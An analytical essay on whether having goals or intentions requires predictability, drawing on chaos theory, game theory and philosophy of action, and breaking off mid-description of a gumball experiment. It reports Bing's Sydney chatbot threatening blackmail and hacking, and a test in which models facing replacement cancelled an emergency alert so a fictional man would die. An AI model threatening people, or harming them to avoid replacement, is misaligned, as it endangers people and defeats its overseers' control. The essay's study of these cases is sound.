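# Does having intentions require predictability? Stable goals in people, chaotic systems and AI

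## The argument and its premises

An intention is a commitment to a course of action, such as returning a library book on Saturday or giving up smoking in the new year. Philosophers of action study what this commitment consists of and how it differs from a wish. Courts and ordinary people also rely on the concept when they blame a deliberate injury more than an accidental one. A question common to these fields is how steady a being has to be to have intentions at all. If someone's conduct changed from minute to minute for no discoverable reason, people would naturally doubt that the person had any aim. The same doubt now arises about AI systems, which can behave very differently from one occasion to the next.

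In February 2023 Microsoft gave selected users access to a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. The chatbot, codenamed Sydney, wrote to the philosophy professor Seth Lazar "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you", and then deleted its messages, according to TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter*. It repeatedly told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him. At other times it worked perfectly well, as The Conversation noted. Did the chatbot mean its threat to Lazar?

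Microsoft said that very long chats could confuse the chatbot about which question it was answering, and that it tended to reflect the tone in which users addressed it, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft explains Bing Chat's bizarre behavior*. Neither explanation mentioned any aim of the chatbot's own. When a person makes a threat, one can wait to see what they do next, but this is little help with a system that mostly just writes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes the general point that in pure conversation a language model has no strong distinction between acting and speaking, so when it contradicts itself, there is no obvious way to decide which statement to take as its real view.

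### Why the same chatbot gives different answers

Sydney ran on a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. The network takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software then picks a token, adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, lists the usual ways of picking: take the likeliest token every time, draw at random from the few likeliest, or adjust a setting called temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more or less likely to be drawn. With any random draw, the same prompt can produce different answers, and because each token becomes part of the input for the next, one early draw can change the rest of the reply.

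Even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token, the same prompt can produce different answers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this variation mainly to how busy the server is. Computers round numbers as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Servers process many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch changes the order of the sums, so other people's requests can change the answer you get.

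A session is one conversation or one task run, with its own context, meaning the text that the model is working from. Every Bing session began with the same instructions from Microsoft, which users could not see and which included an order not to disclose the name Sydney, as a commentary in the AI Incident Database sets out. By default a language model carries nothing over from one session to another. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) counts this statelessness, along with random generation, among the technical features that affect whether anyone can hold such a system responsible. Developers can get round it by having software save notes and load them into later sessions, and *Empty Commitments* (2026) describes agents with this kind of managed memory. (An agent in this sense is a language model that can also use tools, for instance to run code.)

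### The argument in five steps

According to one argument, Sydney did not mean the threat because it was not the kind of thing that could mean anything.

1. A being has intentions in a morally relevant sense only if it reliably carries out its plans.
2. It has such intentions only if it has a stable mind that lasts over time.
3. A chaotic system has neither.
4. So a chaotic system has no intentions in that sense.
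5. So a chaotic system has no goals.

The premises come from separate literatures, and most people who hold a version of one would not accept the others.

Step 1 is close to control accounts of intentional action, which tie such action to the capacity to carry out a plan repeatedly across varied circumstances. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2024) also treats robust dispositions to act as necessary for having beliefs, desires and intentions, and leaves open whether language models have such dispositions.

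Step 2 draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's planning theory. *Acting with AI* (2026) summarises the theory as holding that intentions must persist long enough to coordinate later behaviour. Computer scientists have built on similar ideas, and *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) recounts that the standard formal models of artificial agents define intention through persistent goals. But lasting "long enough to coordinate later behaviour" is a much weaker requirement than "a mind that lasts", since an intention to boil an egg only has to last about five minutes.

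The closest claim to step 3 is the "hot mess" hypothesis of Sohl-Dickstein (2023), that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherently it behaves. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested it in language models in *The Hot Mess of AI*. Both works are about inconsistency, which differs from chaos in the mathematical sense. Mathematical chaos is deterministic behaviour in which tiny differences at the start grow exponentially, so that long-range forecasts of the exact state fail. Random variation between runs is noise. Step 3 seems plausible partly because people use "chaotic" in everyday speech for both chaos and noise, and for moody people too.

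Step 4 follows from the first three. The most similar published argument is Keshet's numbered argument that language models are not proper subjects of moral responsibility. But that argument is based on commitment and on owning one's actions, and a perfectly predictable language model would fail its test just as badly. On step 5, some proposals about digital minds make consistent goals a condition of moral standing, so they at least treat inconsistency as a reason to doubt that the goals exist.

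### Desires, intentions, plans and goals

The move from step 4 to step 5 treats "no intentions" and "no goals" as nearly the same thing. Ordinary cases pull them apart.

A desire is a pull towards some state of affairs. People have many desires at once, these often conflict, and some are for things nobody can do anything about, such as sunshine tomorrow, which you can want but not intend. An intention settles what to do. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives the example of people who intend to exercise but don't want to. Most philosophers would say that they do want to, in the thin sense that trying to get something shows that you want it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), they lack an appetite for it. Either way, intending adds something to wanting. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes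 the addition as a filter: an agent that has adopted an intention stops reconsidering every option at every moment and looks only at those that fit. For example, a woman who has decided to catch the 7:40 train to Leeds turns down a late film the night before without reconsidering the whole trip.

Her intention belongs to a larger plan, which will usually be partial. She knows she is going to Leeds and will see her sister, but she will work out lunch when she gets there.

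A goal, the least demanding of the four, is an outcome that a system's behaviour is organised to bring about. It need not involve a plan. A dog that wants the sausage on the table will try the chair, then the bench, then whining at its owner, and we need not suppose that it planned this sequence. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) gives the simpler examples of bacteria and the Venus flytrap, whose behaviour serves biological objectives without any intelligence, though the paper does credit them with a persistent internal state. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* offers a test for AI that doesn't mention plans either. Under this test, an AI "wants" an outcome, in the behaviourist sense, if it causes that outcome from many different starting points and despite many different obstacles.

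So step 5 needs a further premise, that whatever has a goal also has an intention of the morally relevant kind. The flytrap is a counterexample if it has goals. Language agents, which are systems built around a language model that store some of their representations as ordinary sentences, may also be counterexamples. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that, on a wide range of theories of belief and desire, language agents can have both. An agent could have such beliefs and desires without ever settling on anything in Bratman's sense, in which case it would have goals but no intentions.

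A defender of the argument might reply that intentions require less than Bratman thinks. Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, argues that an intention is just a desire paired with a belief. On that view, the dog intends to climb the chair as soon as it wants the sausage and believes that the chair will get it there, so there is almost no difference between goals and intentions. But it is then hard to see why having an intention should require reliable execution or a lasting mind, and steps 1 and 2 lose their support. The argument works only if "intention" has a demanding sense at the start and an undemanding one at the end. The phrase "in a morally relevant sense" doesn't solve this problem, because step 4 then denies only intentions in the demanding sense, not goals.

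### What "predictable" can mean

Predictability is supposed to link the reliability in step 1 to the chaos in step 3, but the word has several meanings.

An observer watching a man search for his lost keys can't say whether he will look next in his coat or behind the sofa, but can be fairly sure that he will end up finding them. The man's action predictability is low, meaning that the observer does badly at forecasting what he will do next. His outcome predictability is high because the observer can forecast where he will end up, whatever route he takes. If step 1 requires either kind of predictability, it requires outcome predictability. When an erratic system unsettles people, it is more often because it lacks action predictability.

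An observer can also know the general pattern of someone's behaviour without being able to predict any single instance. In a test by the AI company Anthropic, a range of models under threat of replacement could cancel an emergency alert and so leave a fictional man called Kyle to die. LawAI, a legal research institute, reports that the models cancelled it about 60 percent of the time on average. DeepSeek-R1 did so 94 percent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 always accepted its replacement. For a model near the average, predictions about a single run would often be wrong, but a prediction of its rate over the next thousand runs of the same test would be much more reliable.

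All of these are forecasts by an observer. An agent also has expectations about its own conduct, and some philosophers see a tight connection between these and intention. Paul Grice noticed that it is odd to say "I intend to do A, but I might not do it". One explanation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as widespread, is that intending to do something involves believing that you will do it. Some cases are awkward for this explanation. For example, a smoker who has failed to quit five times can intend to quit again and honestly put the chance at one in four. Even if the explanation is right, the belief that matters is the agent's own, and a woman whose friends can never guess what she will do next may know it herself.

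### Part of having a goal, or evidence of one

Suppose that a system is unpredictable in whichever of these senses seems most damaging. Whether it can still have a goal depends on how predictability is related to goals. Predictability may be part of what having a goal is, as having three sides is part of being a triangle, in which case the system has no goal. Or it may only be our evidence for a goal, as a fever is evidence of an infection. The system could then have a goal despite being unpredictable, just as a patient can be infected without having a fever.

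Under the first claim, if Sydney's behaviour fell into no pattern of the right kind, there was no goal behind the threat and nothing further to find out. Under the second, an observer who saw only erratic behaviour would not know whether Sydney had a goal. Step 5 is that a chaotic system *has* no goals, so it needs the first claim, but much of what makes the argument persuasive supports only the second. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, for example, describes a problem about knowledge. It says that attributing goals to language models is hard because researchers are unsure of a model's beliefs and its drives at the same time, and so can't use one to work out the other.

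Interpretationists defend the first claim. They hold that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways best explained by attributing them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett coined the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) draws a more cautious conclusion from Dennett's criterion, that the usefulness of ascribing agency to a system is "at least good evidence" that the system is an intentional agent. LawAI's commentary on the Kyle test is more cautious still. It argues that the language of the guilty mind gives the best understanding of what the models did, but expressly declines to say that they have "true" intentions.

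If predictability is only evidence, other evidence could make up for its absence. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) looks for such evidence inside models as they write code, and sets out three marks of having a goal. Pre-commitment means that the model forms the intent before it begins to act. Plasticity means that the same internal state can guide the same action in different environments. Persistence means that the state lasts for a time while it guides the work. The researchers could change the model's course of action by intervening on its internal states at certain points. Such evidence does not depend on predicting the model's next output, so in principle it could reveal a goal in a system whose outward behaviour looks disordered.

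## What chaos and randomness rule out

According to step 3 of the argument, a chaotic system neither carries out plans reliably nor has a stable mind. We can test the claim about reliability mathematically, because chaos has a fairly exact meaning.

Suppose that an observer measures a system and gets its state wrong by a small amount, d(0). In a chaotic system, the gap between the forecast and the truth grows on average like this:

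d(t) = d(0) · e^(λt)

Here t is time, e is the number 2.718..., and λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which small errors grow. If λ is negative, errors shrink. If λ is positive, they grow exponentially, and a forecaster who can tolerate an error of size ε has only until d(t) reaches ε. Setting d(T) = ε and taking logarithms gives the time at which the forecast fails:

T = (1/λ) · ln(ε / d(0))

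In *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?*, Angelidis, Makris and colleagues (2025) call this time the horizon of predictability. Because the horizon depends on the logarithm of the starting error, better measurement extends it only a little. If ε is 1 and the starting error is 10⁻⁵, doubling the horizon requires cutting that error to 10⁻¹⁰.

A chaotic system makes small errors grow and also folds diverging paths back into a limited region, so that they mix. Growing errors alone are not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) gives the example of the rule x → 1.1x, under which errors grow by a tenth at every step but the value just keeps getting larger. Mathematicians and scientists have not settled on one exact definition of chaos, but under all the usual ones the same state always leads to the same future, and forecasts fail because nobody knows the present state exactly.

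### Thirty-three steps

The logistic map, a standard example of chaos, repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.2, the sequence runs 0.64, 0.9216, 0.2890, 0.8219, and so on without settling down.

If x = sin²θ, then 4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ), so each step of the map x → 4x(1 − x) doubles the angle θ and any error in it. The map's Lyapunov exponent λ therefore satisfies e^λ = 2, which gives λ = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. An error of 10⁻¹⁰ reaches the size of the whole range after ln(10¹⁰)/ln 2 ≈ 33.2 steps. Each further decimal place of accuracy at the start adds only about 3.3 steps.

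The same trigonometry gives an exact formula for the value after n steps, sin²(2ⁿθ), which can be evaluated at step 1,000 without calculating the earlier steps. But the 2ⁿ multiplies the error in θ just as the step-by-step calculation does, and Angelidis and colleagues prove that the horizon is practically the same either way.

Forecasters usually also work with a slightly wrong rule. Aksoy (2024), in *A Monte Carlo approach to understanding the impacts of initial-condition uncertainty*, ran pairs of logistic maps from slightly different starts and counted the forecast as lost once the two differed by 0.1. When both maps used the same rule, shrinking the starting difference kept extending the forecast. When the rules also differed slightly, the gains eventually stopped, and only a better rule could have extended the forecast further.

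However, λ is an average, and the rate at which errors grow can vary a lot around it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an error that grows over five steps by factors of 4, 3, 1/3, 4 and 2. It ends up 32 times larger, an average doubling per step, even though it shrank on the third. In the logistic map, small errors grow fastest when x is near 0 or 1 and shrink when it is near 0.5. *Local optimal prediction exploiting strangeness* reports a similar pattern in Edward Lorenz's model of convection. The time an error takes to double there depends on the system's current state, so a forecaster who knows this can tell which forecasts to trust.

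The general pattern also remains predictable long after the exact state no longer is. From almost any starting point, the logistic map spends a third of its time below 1/4, a third above 3/4 and a third in between. Weather forecasters use the same idea when they run a model many times from slightly different measurements and forecast a 30 percent chance of rain. The encyclopedia calls it "a myth" that chaotic systems are unpredictable, which is fair if "unpredictable" means unpredictable in every respect.

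Chaos does rule out one kind of control. To make the logistic map land within 0.1 of a chosen value after 33 steps by choosing only the starting value, someone would have to set that starting value to an accuracy of about 10⁻¹¹. Babcock and McShea's *Agency as Internal Control* takes a similar example from Dennett, in which someone throws dice in a deterministic world. The thrower's movements determine how the dice land, but the thrower has no control over the result.

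This changes if someone can make corrections along the way. The value 3/4 is a fixed point of the logistic map, since 4 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/4, but it is unstable. A value off by 0.001 will be off by about 0.002 after one step, and after eight or so it will no longer be close to 3/4. Someone who sees the deviation after the first step can correct it with a nudge of about 0.002, and the nudges can stay small as long as they come early.

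### A chaotic system that reaches its target

A system can even be chaotic and correct itself. Let y be its distance from some target, positive on one side and negative on the other. At each step it halves the distance, but a disturbance n knocks it off a little:

y → y/2 + n

Let the disturbance come from a logistic map, with n = 0.2x − 0.1, so that n jumps about chaotically but always stays between −0.1 and 0.1. Start the system at a distance of 100. In the worst case every disturbance pushes away from the target, and the distance goes to 50.1, then 25.15, then 12.675. After ten steps, what remains of the original distance is 100/2¹⁰, or about 0.098. The ten disturbances can add at most

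0.1 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... + 1/2⁹) ≈ 0.2

So the system is within 0.3 of its target, and it eventually stays within about 0.2 of it. The whole system is still chaotic, because its largest Lyapunov exponent is still ln 2. An observer who knows x to ten decimal places can't predict which side of the target the system will be on after 40 steps, but can be very confident that it will be close to the target.

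A system counts as chaotic if errors grow in at least one direction, whatever happens in the others. In this one, errors in x double at every step while errors in y halve, and the target is a value of y. The disturbance is chaotic but the halving is not, so the label "chaotic" is a poor guide to whether the system will reach its target. Even if this system has no plan, the same arithmetic would apply to a helmsman who has one and halves his boat's error at every step through chaotic gusts. The boat would end up just as close to its course.

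The argument also holds if n is noise, like the random draws that vary a language model's output. If the disturbances are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1, the distance settles to a standard deviation of about 0.115. How closely the system stays to its target depends on the size of the disturbances relative to the strength of the correction, not on whether they are chaotic or random. If the system removed only a hundredth of its distance at each step, disturbances of up to 0.1 could hold it as far as 10 from the target, and with no correction at all, nothing would keep it near.

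### Persistence and plasticity

The chaotic controller has two marks of goal-directed behaviour identified by the philosopher Ernest Nagel, persistence and plasticity. Babcock and McShea define persistence as the tendency to return to a course after being knocked off it, and plasticity as the tendency to find that course from many different starting points. If someone pushes the controller to a distance of 50 from the target, it will be within 0.25 ten steps later, and any start within 100 would work equally well.

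A dung beetle that has rolled a ball of dung needs to get away from the pile before other beetles steal the ball. It steers by polarised light in the sky and keeps a straight course over stones, through grass and across an experimenter's hand. When researchers blocked beetles' view of the sky with headshields, the beetles could not find their way from the pile. Babcock and McShea take this as support for their field theory, in which a goal-directed thing gets its direction from a larger structure around it, here the light.

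The bacterium *E. coli* shows that the movements themselves can be random. It swims in straight runs, and between runs it tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Its runs are longer when the concentration of food is higher. Nobody can predict the next heading, but on average the bacterium moves towards the food. This progress would be hard to understand if unpredictable systems could not have goals.

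### The ball in the bowl

Some theorists go further and say that a goal is an attractor, a state or pattern that a system settles into from a range of starting points. *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* (2014) gives a strict formal version, in which an individual that enters its goal state never leaves it.

The obvious objection is that this would give goals to very simple objects. A ball rolling into a bowl also ends up at the bottom from many starting points and returns there after a push. Babcock and McShea more or less accept this. They count a rock falling down a well as minimally goal-directed, but say it lacks agency because nothing inside it directs it. *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (Heylighen, 2022) defines a goal as an attractor far from equilibrium, one that a system needs a continuing flow of energy to maintain. That excludes the ball, which comes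 to rest at equilibrium.

Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, raise a different worry about treating goals as attractors. If a goal is whatever state a system ends in, no system can ever fail, and the main goal of every living thing is to die. Goals also disappear once they are reached, while a plain attractor remains. They suggest that goals are transient attractors, which form, guide behaviour for a while and then dissolve. They mention chaotic itinerancy, in which a system lingers near one pattern and then wanders chaotically to another, as a possible mathematical model, but don't work out the mathematics. If something like this is right, chaos could be part of how an agent moves from one goal to the next.

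In their version of the ball story, the agent is something like whatever shapes the surface the ball rolls on, not the ball itself. Their test is what a system does when things go wrong. Someone at a party who wants a ginger ale and finds none in the fridge tries the pantry, then a shop, then a café. A ball fails the test because it will not climb a ridge to reach a deeper hollow on the other side. A faulty washing machine that keeps repeating the same cycle also fails, even though it is highly predictable.

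The main example is a mistake babies make. An experimenter hides a toy in place A several times, and a baby of 8 to 12 months finds it each time. Then the experimenter hides it in place B while the baby watches. After a few seconds' delay, the baby reaches for A again. Psychologists can predict that the baby will reach for A and fail to find the toy, but the baby is still trying to get it.

*A Matter of Time* (2026) argues that a system that returns to an attractor after a disturbance may still not be an agent, because agency also requires anticipating the future. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) holds that one can describe any system with inputs and outputs as if it had a goal, so deciding whether it really has one requires a further standard, and the choice of standard is arbitrary. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) argues that the same physical system may or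 may not look goal-directed depending on which part of it one calls the agent.

The objection that convergence is too easy to achieve therefore has some force, but it doesn't support step 3. A chaotic system could meet each of the proposed extra requirements (a supply of energy, alternative means, anticipation), and a perfectly regular system could fail to. A pendulum clock, for example, is very regular but has no alternative means and anticipates nothing.

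An experiment with simulated creatures shows how an erratic route can lead to a stable result. In *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026) used Lenia, a grid of cells that all follow one fixed, deterministic rule. Some patterns hold their shape as they travel across the grid, and the researchers call these patterns creatures. They tested four creatures, facing in 360 different directions, in ten environments containing patches from which no information could reach the creatures. Three of the four tended to turn away from the patches, although the rule wasn't designed to make them do so.

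The researchers also blocked small spots within each creature. In one species, shifting the spot slightly could determine whether the creature turned gently or reversed completely, but it could regain its form in both cases. The researchers interpret changes of heading as a means to a more basic goal, preserving form, which an observer who tracked only headings would have missed.

### Being unpredictable on purpose

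Sometimes an agent has to be unpredictable to get what it wants. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails on a coin. The first player wins a pound from the second if the coins match and pays the second a pound if they differ.

Suppose that the first player shows heads 60 percent of the time and the second player notices. The second player then always shows tails, and the first player's average winnings per round are

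0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × (+1) = −0.2

Over 1,000 rounds that is an expected loss of £200. A player who alternates heads and tails does much worse, losing every round once the opponent spots the pattern. Mixing heads and tails equally and without a pattern is the only strategy that guarantees breaking even on average, because the expected result per round is 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (+1) = 0 whatever the opponent does.

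Each of this player's rounds is as unpredictable as the coins, with a win and a loss equally likely, but the player controls the long-run average. Over 1,000 rounds the total usually falls within about £60 of zero, far from the £200 loss of the player who leans towards heads.

The player could use a chaotic process just as effectively as a random one. For example, the player could secretly pick a starting value, run the logistic map and show heads whenever its value is above 1/2. To an opponent who did not know the starting value, the results would look just like tosses of a fair coin. An opponent who knew it to ten decimal places could win nearly all of the first thirty rounds but would then have to guess.

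Prey animals face a similar problem. Some moths can hear the calls of a hunting bat. If the bat is far off, they turn and fly away in a straight line, but if it is close they loop, spiral or dive, in a sequence that varies from one attack to the next. Biologists call such behaviour protean, after the Greek sea god Proteus, who kept changing shape to avoid capture. The moth's flight becomes erratic when the bat is near enough to intercept it, which is when being hard to predict helps most. This timing suggests that the moth has not merely panicked and lost control of its flight.

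### Knowing the result but not the moves

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the general point with chess. An amateur watching Garry Kasparov play a weaker grandmaster cannot predict Kasparov's next move. If asked to guess, the amateur would name whatever move looked best, and would name the same move if the weaker player were in that position. But because the amateur believes Kasparov is the better player, they predict that the game will end in one of the enormous number of positions in which Kasparov has won.

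The standard Elo formula forecasts chess results from the two players' ratings alone, without predicting any moves. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 percent of the available points. Against an equal, however, Kasparov's results would be about as uncertain as his moves, and that would be no reason to think he had stopped trying to win.

### Does agency need an open future?

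Some philosophers think the argument is backwards, and that a being whose every move was fixed in advance would not be an agent at all. They are libertarians about free will (the term is unrelated to politics), meaning they believe in free will and think it is incompatible with determinism.

Helen Steward, in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), argues that to act is to settle something, such as whether one's arm goes up. If the past and the laws of nature had already settled it, the agent would have nothing left to settle. Steward applies this to many animals as well as to people. Robert Kane, in *The Significance of Free Will* (1996), defends a weaker requirement, that most of our actions can follow from our characters provided that some of the earlier choices that formed those characters were undetermined. In Kane's example of such a choice, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting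 sees an assault and is torn between stopping to help and hurrying on. Kane suggests that chaos might amplify tiny quantum events in the brain at such moments.

The usual reply is the luck objection. Two worlds could be exactly alike up to the moment of choice, yet the woman stops in one and walks on in the other. Since everything about her was the same, including her reasons and efforts, nothing about her explains the difference. The difference therefore looks like luck, which seems a poor basis for agency.

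Kane answers that the businesswoman was trying both to stop and to walk on, each for reasons of her own, so she meant to do whichever she ends up doing. He compares her with a man who brings his arm down on a glass table to smash it. Even if some undetermined event in his nerves could have made the blow too weak, he is responsible for breaking the table if it breaks. This seems right about the table, and it shows that chance need not turn an action into an accident. The comparison is less convincing for the businesswoman, because the man was trying to do only one thing. Her reasons explain why she stopped, but not why she stopped when she could as easily have walked on. Kane concedes that her past cannot fully explain this.

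These philosophers require that the future be open, which is different from its being hard to forecast. A choice with a 99 percent chance of going one way is easy to predict even though it is undetermined. A chaotic system is fully determined despite being hard to predict, so on Steward's view it would not be an agent, for the same reason that clockwork is not. Babcock and McShea, following Dennett, reject the requirement and say that agency depends on control, which a deterministic system can have. Neither side treats unpredictability in itself as a reason to deny that something is an agent.

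### Where step 3 is true

Some systems do fit step 3, including the logistic map. A hundred copies of it that start within 10⁻¹⁰ of one another are scattered over the whole range after 40 steps, whereas a hundred copies of the chaotic controller that start anywhere between −100 and 100 all lie in a band 0.6 wide after ten steps. The logistic map has no value that it keeps coming back to, and a push simply sends it somewhere else. An *E. coli* bacterium with no food gradient around it is similar. It still tumbles and runs, but it isn't getting anywhere in particular.

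A person could be like this too. They might set out for the shops and turn back halfway, start a letter and leave it unfinished, and end each day somewhere that none of their aims would explain. But before concluding that no aim explains what someone does, one has to check the right outcome. A good player of matching pennies has wins and losses that vary from round to round, but their average result is stable. Not every regularity is evidence of an aim, since dice always come to rest, and so does the ball in the bowl. Step 3 is true of systems whose outcomes vary as widely as their actions and that have no result they keep reaching by changing what they do.

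## How reliably a plan must be carried out

According to step 1 of the argument, a being has intentions in a morally relevant sense only if it reliably carries out its plans. Much of this step's appeal comes from cases like that of a novice archer who aims at the bull's-eye and hits it with her first arrow, then misses it with her next fifty. Most people would hesitate to say that she hit it intentionally.

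But hitting the bull's-eye intentionally is different from intending to hit it, and both are different from being to blame for the result. If the archer had aimed at a rival and killed him with the same lucky shot, nobody would excuse her on the grounds that she couldn't do it twice. Reliability might matter to acting intentionally but not to intending or to blame, so the archer's case doesn't yet support step 1.

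### Beginner's luck

Alfred Mele and Paul Moser's *Intentional Action* (1994) gives a detailed account of how luck can stop an action from being intentional. Shepherd (2021) sets out their account in *The Shape of Agency* before defending a simpler one. For Mele and Moser, someone who does something intentionally must be following a plan that is part of her intention. Things must also happen roughly as her evidence gave her reason to expect, or else her success must display a reliable skill. Finally, her method must be reliable, and its reliability must depend on her control over the result. The archer followed her plan as well as she could, but she had little or no skill, and shooting as she did was an unreliable way to hit a bull's-eye.

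Mele and Moser explain this reliability in terms of prediction. A method is reliable if someone who knew the agent's evidence and skill could reasonably predict that it would work. This is outcome predictability, since the predictor has to forecast that the archer will hit the target, but not how she will stand or when she will let go of the string. So on at least one serious theory, an action has to be predictable in this sense to be intentional. But the requirement applies to each action separately, so an archer whose shots are hopeless can still open the gate to the range intentionally.

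Mele and Moser argue that a high chance of success is not enough to make an outcome intentional. In a case they credit to Michael Costa, a man called Mike rolls two fair dice and wins $20 unless both show six. He rolls a seven and wins. Only one of the 36 equally likely rolls loses, so his chance of winning was 35/36, or about 97 percent. Mele and Moser say he did not avoid the double six intentionally, because he had no control over how the dice landed.

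Shepherd disagrees, and compares Mike with a basketball player, Nash, who makes 92 percent of his free throws. Some misses are Nash's fault, but sometimes he does everything he can and still misses. If that element of chance doesn't stop Nash's successes from being intentional, Shepherd sees no obvious reason why it should stop Mike's, though he admits this is unintuitive. One difference is that Nash's 92 percent depends on how he throws and would fall sharply if he shut his eyes, whereas Mike's 97 percent would be the same however he rolled the dice.

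### Ten carbon copies

Donald Davidson, in *Essays on Actions and Events* (1980), imagines a writer trying to make ten legible copies at once by pressing hard on a stack of paper with carbon paper between the sheets. The writer doesn't know, or even confidently believe, that it is working. But Davidson thinks that if all ten copies are coming out legible, the writer is certainly making them intentionally.

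The case is a problem for the idea that intending to do something involves believing you will do it. It also casts some doubt on step 1, because the writer's lack of confidence may be justified.

The philosophers Michael Thompson and Will Small reply that such a success would be too lucky to be intentional. According to Shepherd and Carter's *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action* (2023), Thompson compares it to buying a lottery ticket, and Small compares it to an untrained person's attempt to run a four-minute mile. Both defend Elizabeth Anscombe's thesis that people who act intentionally know what they are doing, so they have to deny that a writer who doesn't know what he is doing is doing it intentionally.

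Kirley (2022), in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*, points out that Thompson and Small distinguish two versions of the case. In an ordinary office, a writer who found the bottom copies illegible would take out the good ones and press again on the sheets that were left. Thompson and Small accept that this writer makes ten copies intentionally, however many tries it takes. Suppose that the writer simply starts again each time, and that each attempt has a 30 percent chance of producing all ten. The chance of succeeding at least once in n attempts is

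1 − 0.7ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 30 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 83 percent in five attempts and 97 percent in ten. A plan can therefore be reliable even if each attempt usually fails, provided that the agent notices the failures and tries again.

The dispute is about a writer who gets only one try at making ten copies at once. Kirley argues that even this writer, if successful, differs from a lottery winner. Success would show that the writer has an ability that could be used again in similar circumstances, whereas nobody has an ability to win lotteries. According to Kirley, Thompson and Small confuse a surprise with a fluke. A dancer who has mastered a difficult move in practice may be so nervous on stage that she expects to get it wrong. If she gets it right, she will be surprised, but she will still have done it intentionally.

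Shepherd and Carter use baseball to answer the objection about luck. A batter gets a base hit by hitting the ball into the field and reaching first base before the fielders can stop him. In 2003 Albert Pujols did this in 35.9 percent of his official attempts, compared with a major league average of 26.3 percent. Although he failed nearly two times in three, it is hard to deny that he got many of his 212 hits that year intentionally, and if he didn't, then probably no player ever has. Shepherd and Carter attribute his higher rate to control built up over years of practice, not to luck. They also give everyday examples, such as a cook who intends to crack eggs without dripping any on the counter and often fails.

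Shepherd and Carter hesitate to say that any golfer, even the best, makes a hole-in-one intentionally, since the odds against a professional are about 3,000 to 1. They also note that someone who falls off a bicycle in four attempts out of ten probably can't ride one, although a batter who fails more than six times in ten can be very good. If a 60 percent success rate is too low for cycling and 36 percent is excellent for batting, no single rate can be the threshold for "reliably" in step 1.

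### Eleven bull's-eyes in a hundred throws

A single figure is hard to find because Shepherd defines an agent's control over a goal as the agent's success rate across a well-selected set of circumstances. In each of these circumstances, a plan that includes the goal must help cause what the agent does.

Shepherd illustrates this with a darts player called Bill, who throws 100 times, always intending to hit the bull's-eye. He hits it 11 times, lands within one inch of it 46 times and lands within five inches 82 times. His control is therefore 0.11, 0.46 or 0.82, depending on how close a throw must be to count as a success. One person could call Bill unreliable and another could call him fairly reliable after seeing the same throws, because they have different standards of precision in mind.

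The result also depends on which circumstances one counts. Counting only the archer's first arrow, which hit, gives her a success rate of 100 percent. Shepherd therefore requires a set of circumstances large enough that adding more would barely change the rate. Even 100 throws give only a rough figure for Bill, since a player whose true rate is 11 percent will usually hit between 5 and 17 bull's-eyes in 100 throws. One also has to specify which conditions stay fixed and which vary, including the darts, the venue and how tired the player is.

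Shepherd describes an amateur darts player who plays quite well in his own pub with his own darts, but gets distracted anywhere else. Suppose he hits the treble twenty with 30 percent of his throws at home and 5 percent away. If we count home and away throws equally, his control is 0.175. If we weight them by where he actually plays, and he throws nine darts in ten at home, it is 0.275. A captain picking a team for an away match should use the 5 percent figure rather than either average. Shepherd resists such averaging where it hides the reasons for the difference, and says that control looks more like a histogram with many dimensions than a single number.

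The definition counts only cases in which the relevant plan is at work, so changing one's plans does not in itself reduce one's control. Someone who goes to the pub on three random nights a week may still get there every time he sets out. The same distinction matters for erratic AI systems. In Anthropic's Kyle test, the models that cancelled the alert about 60 percent of the time were presumably not trying and failing to cancel it in the other runs. If so, the 60 percent measures how often they tried to cancel the alert, not how reliably they could do it when they tried.

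Shepherd then defines intentional action as, essentially, exercising enough control in making one's behaviour match a good plan, meaning one that reliably works if the agent follows it. "Enough" is vague, but it probably has to be, given the examples of the batter and the cyclist.

### What people call intentional

Most of these verdicts come from philosophers with theories to defend. Quillien's *Luck and intentional action* (2026) reports three experiments on what other people think.

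In one experiment, 142 participants read about Liz, who wants a green gumball from a machine with two buttons. The G button draws from a container of mostly green gumballs, and the P button from one of mostly purple gumballs. Liz presses G and gets a green one. In half the stories she knows what the buttons do, and in the other half she picks one at random. The machine either works properly or draws from the wrong container, in which case she gets her green gumball by luck. Each participant read all four combinations and rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that she got the green gumball intentionally.

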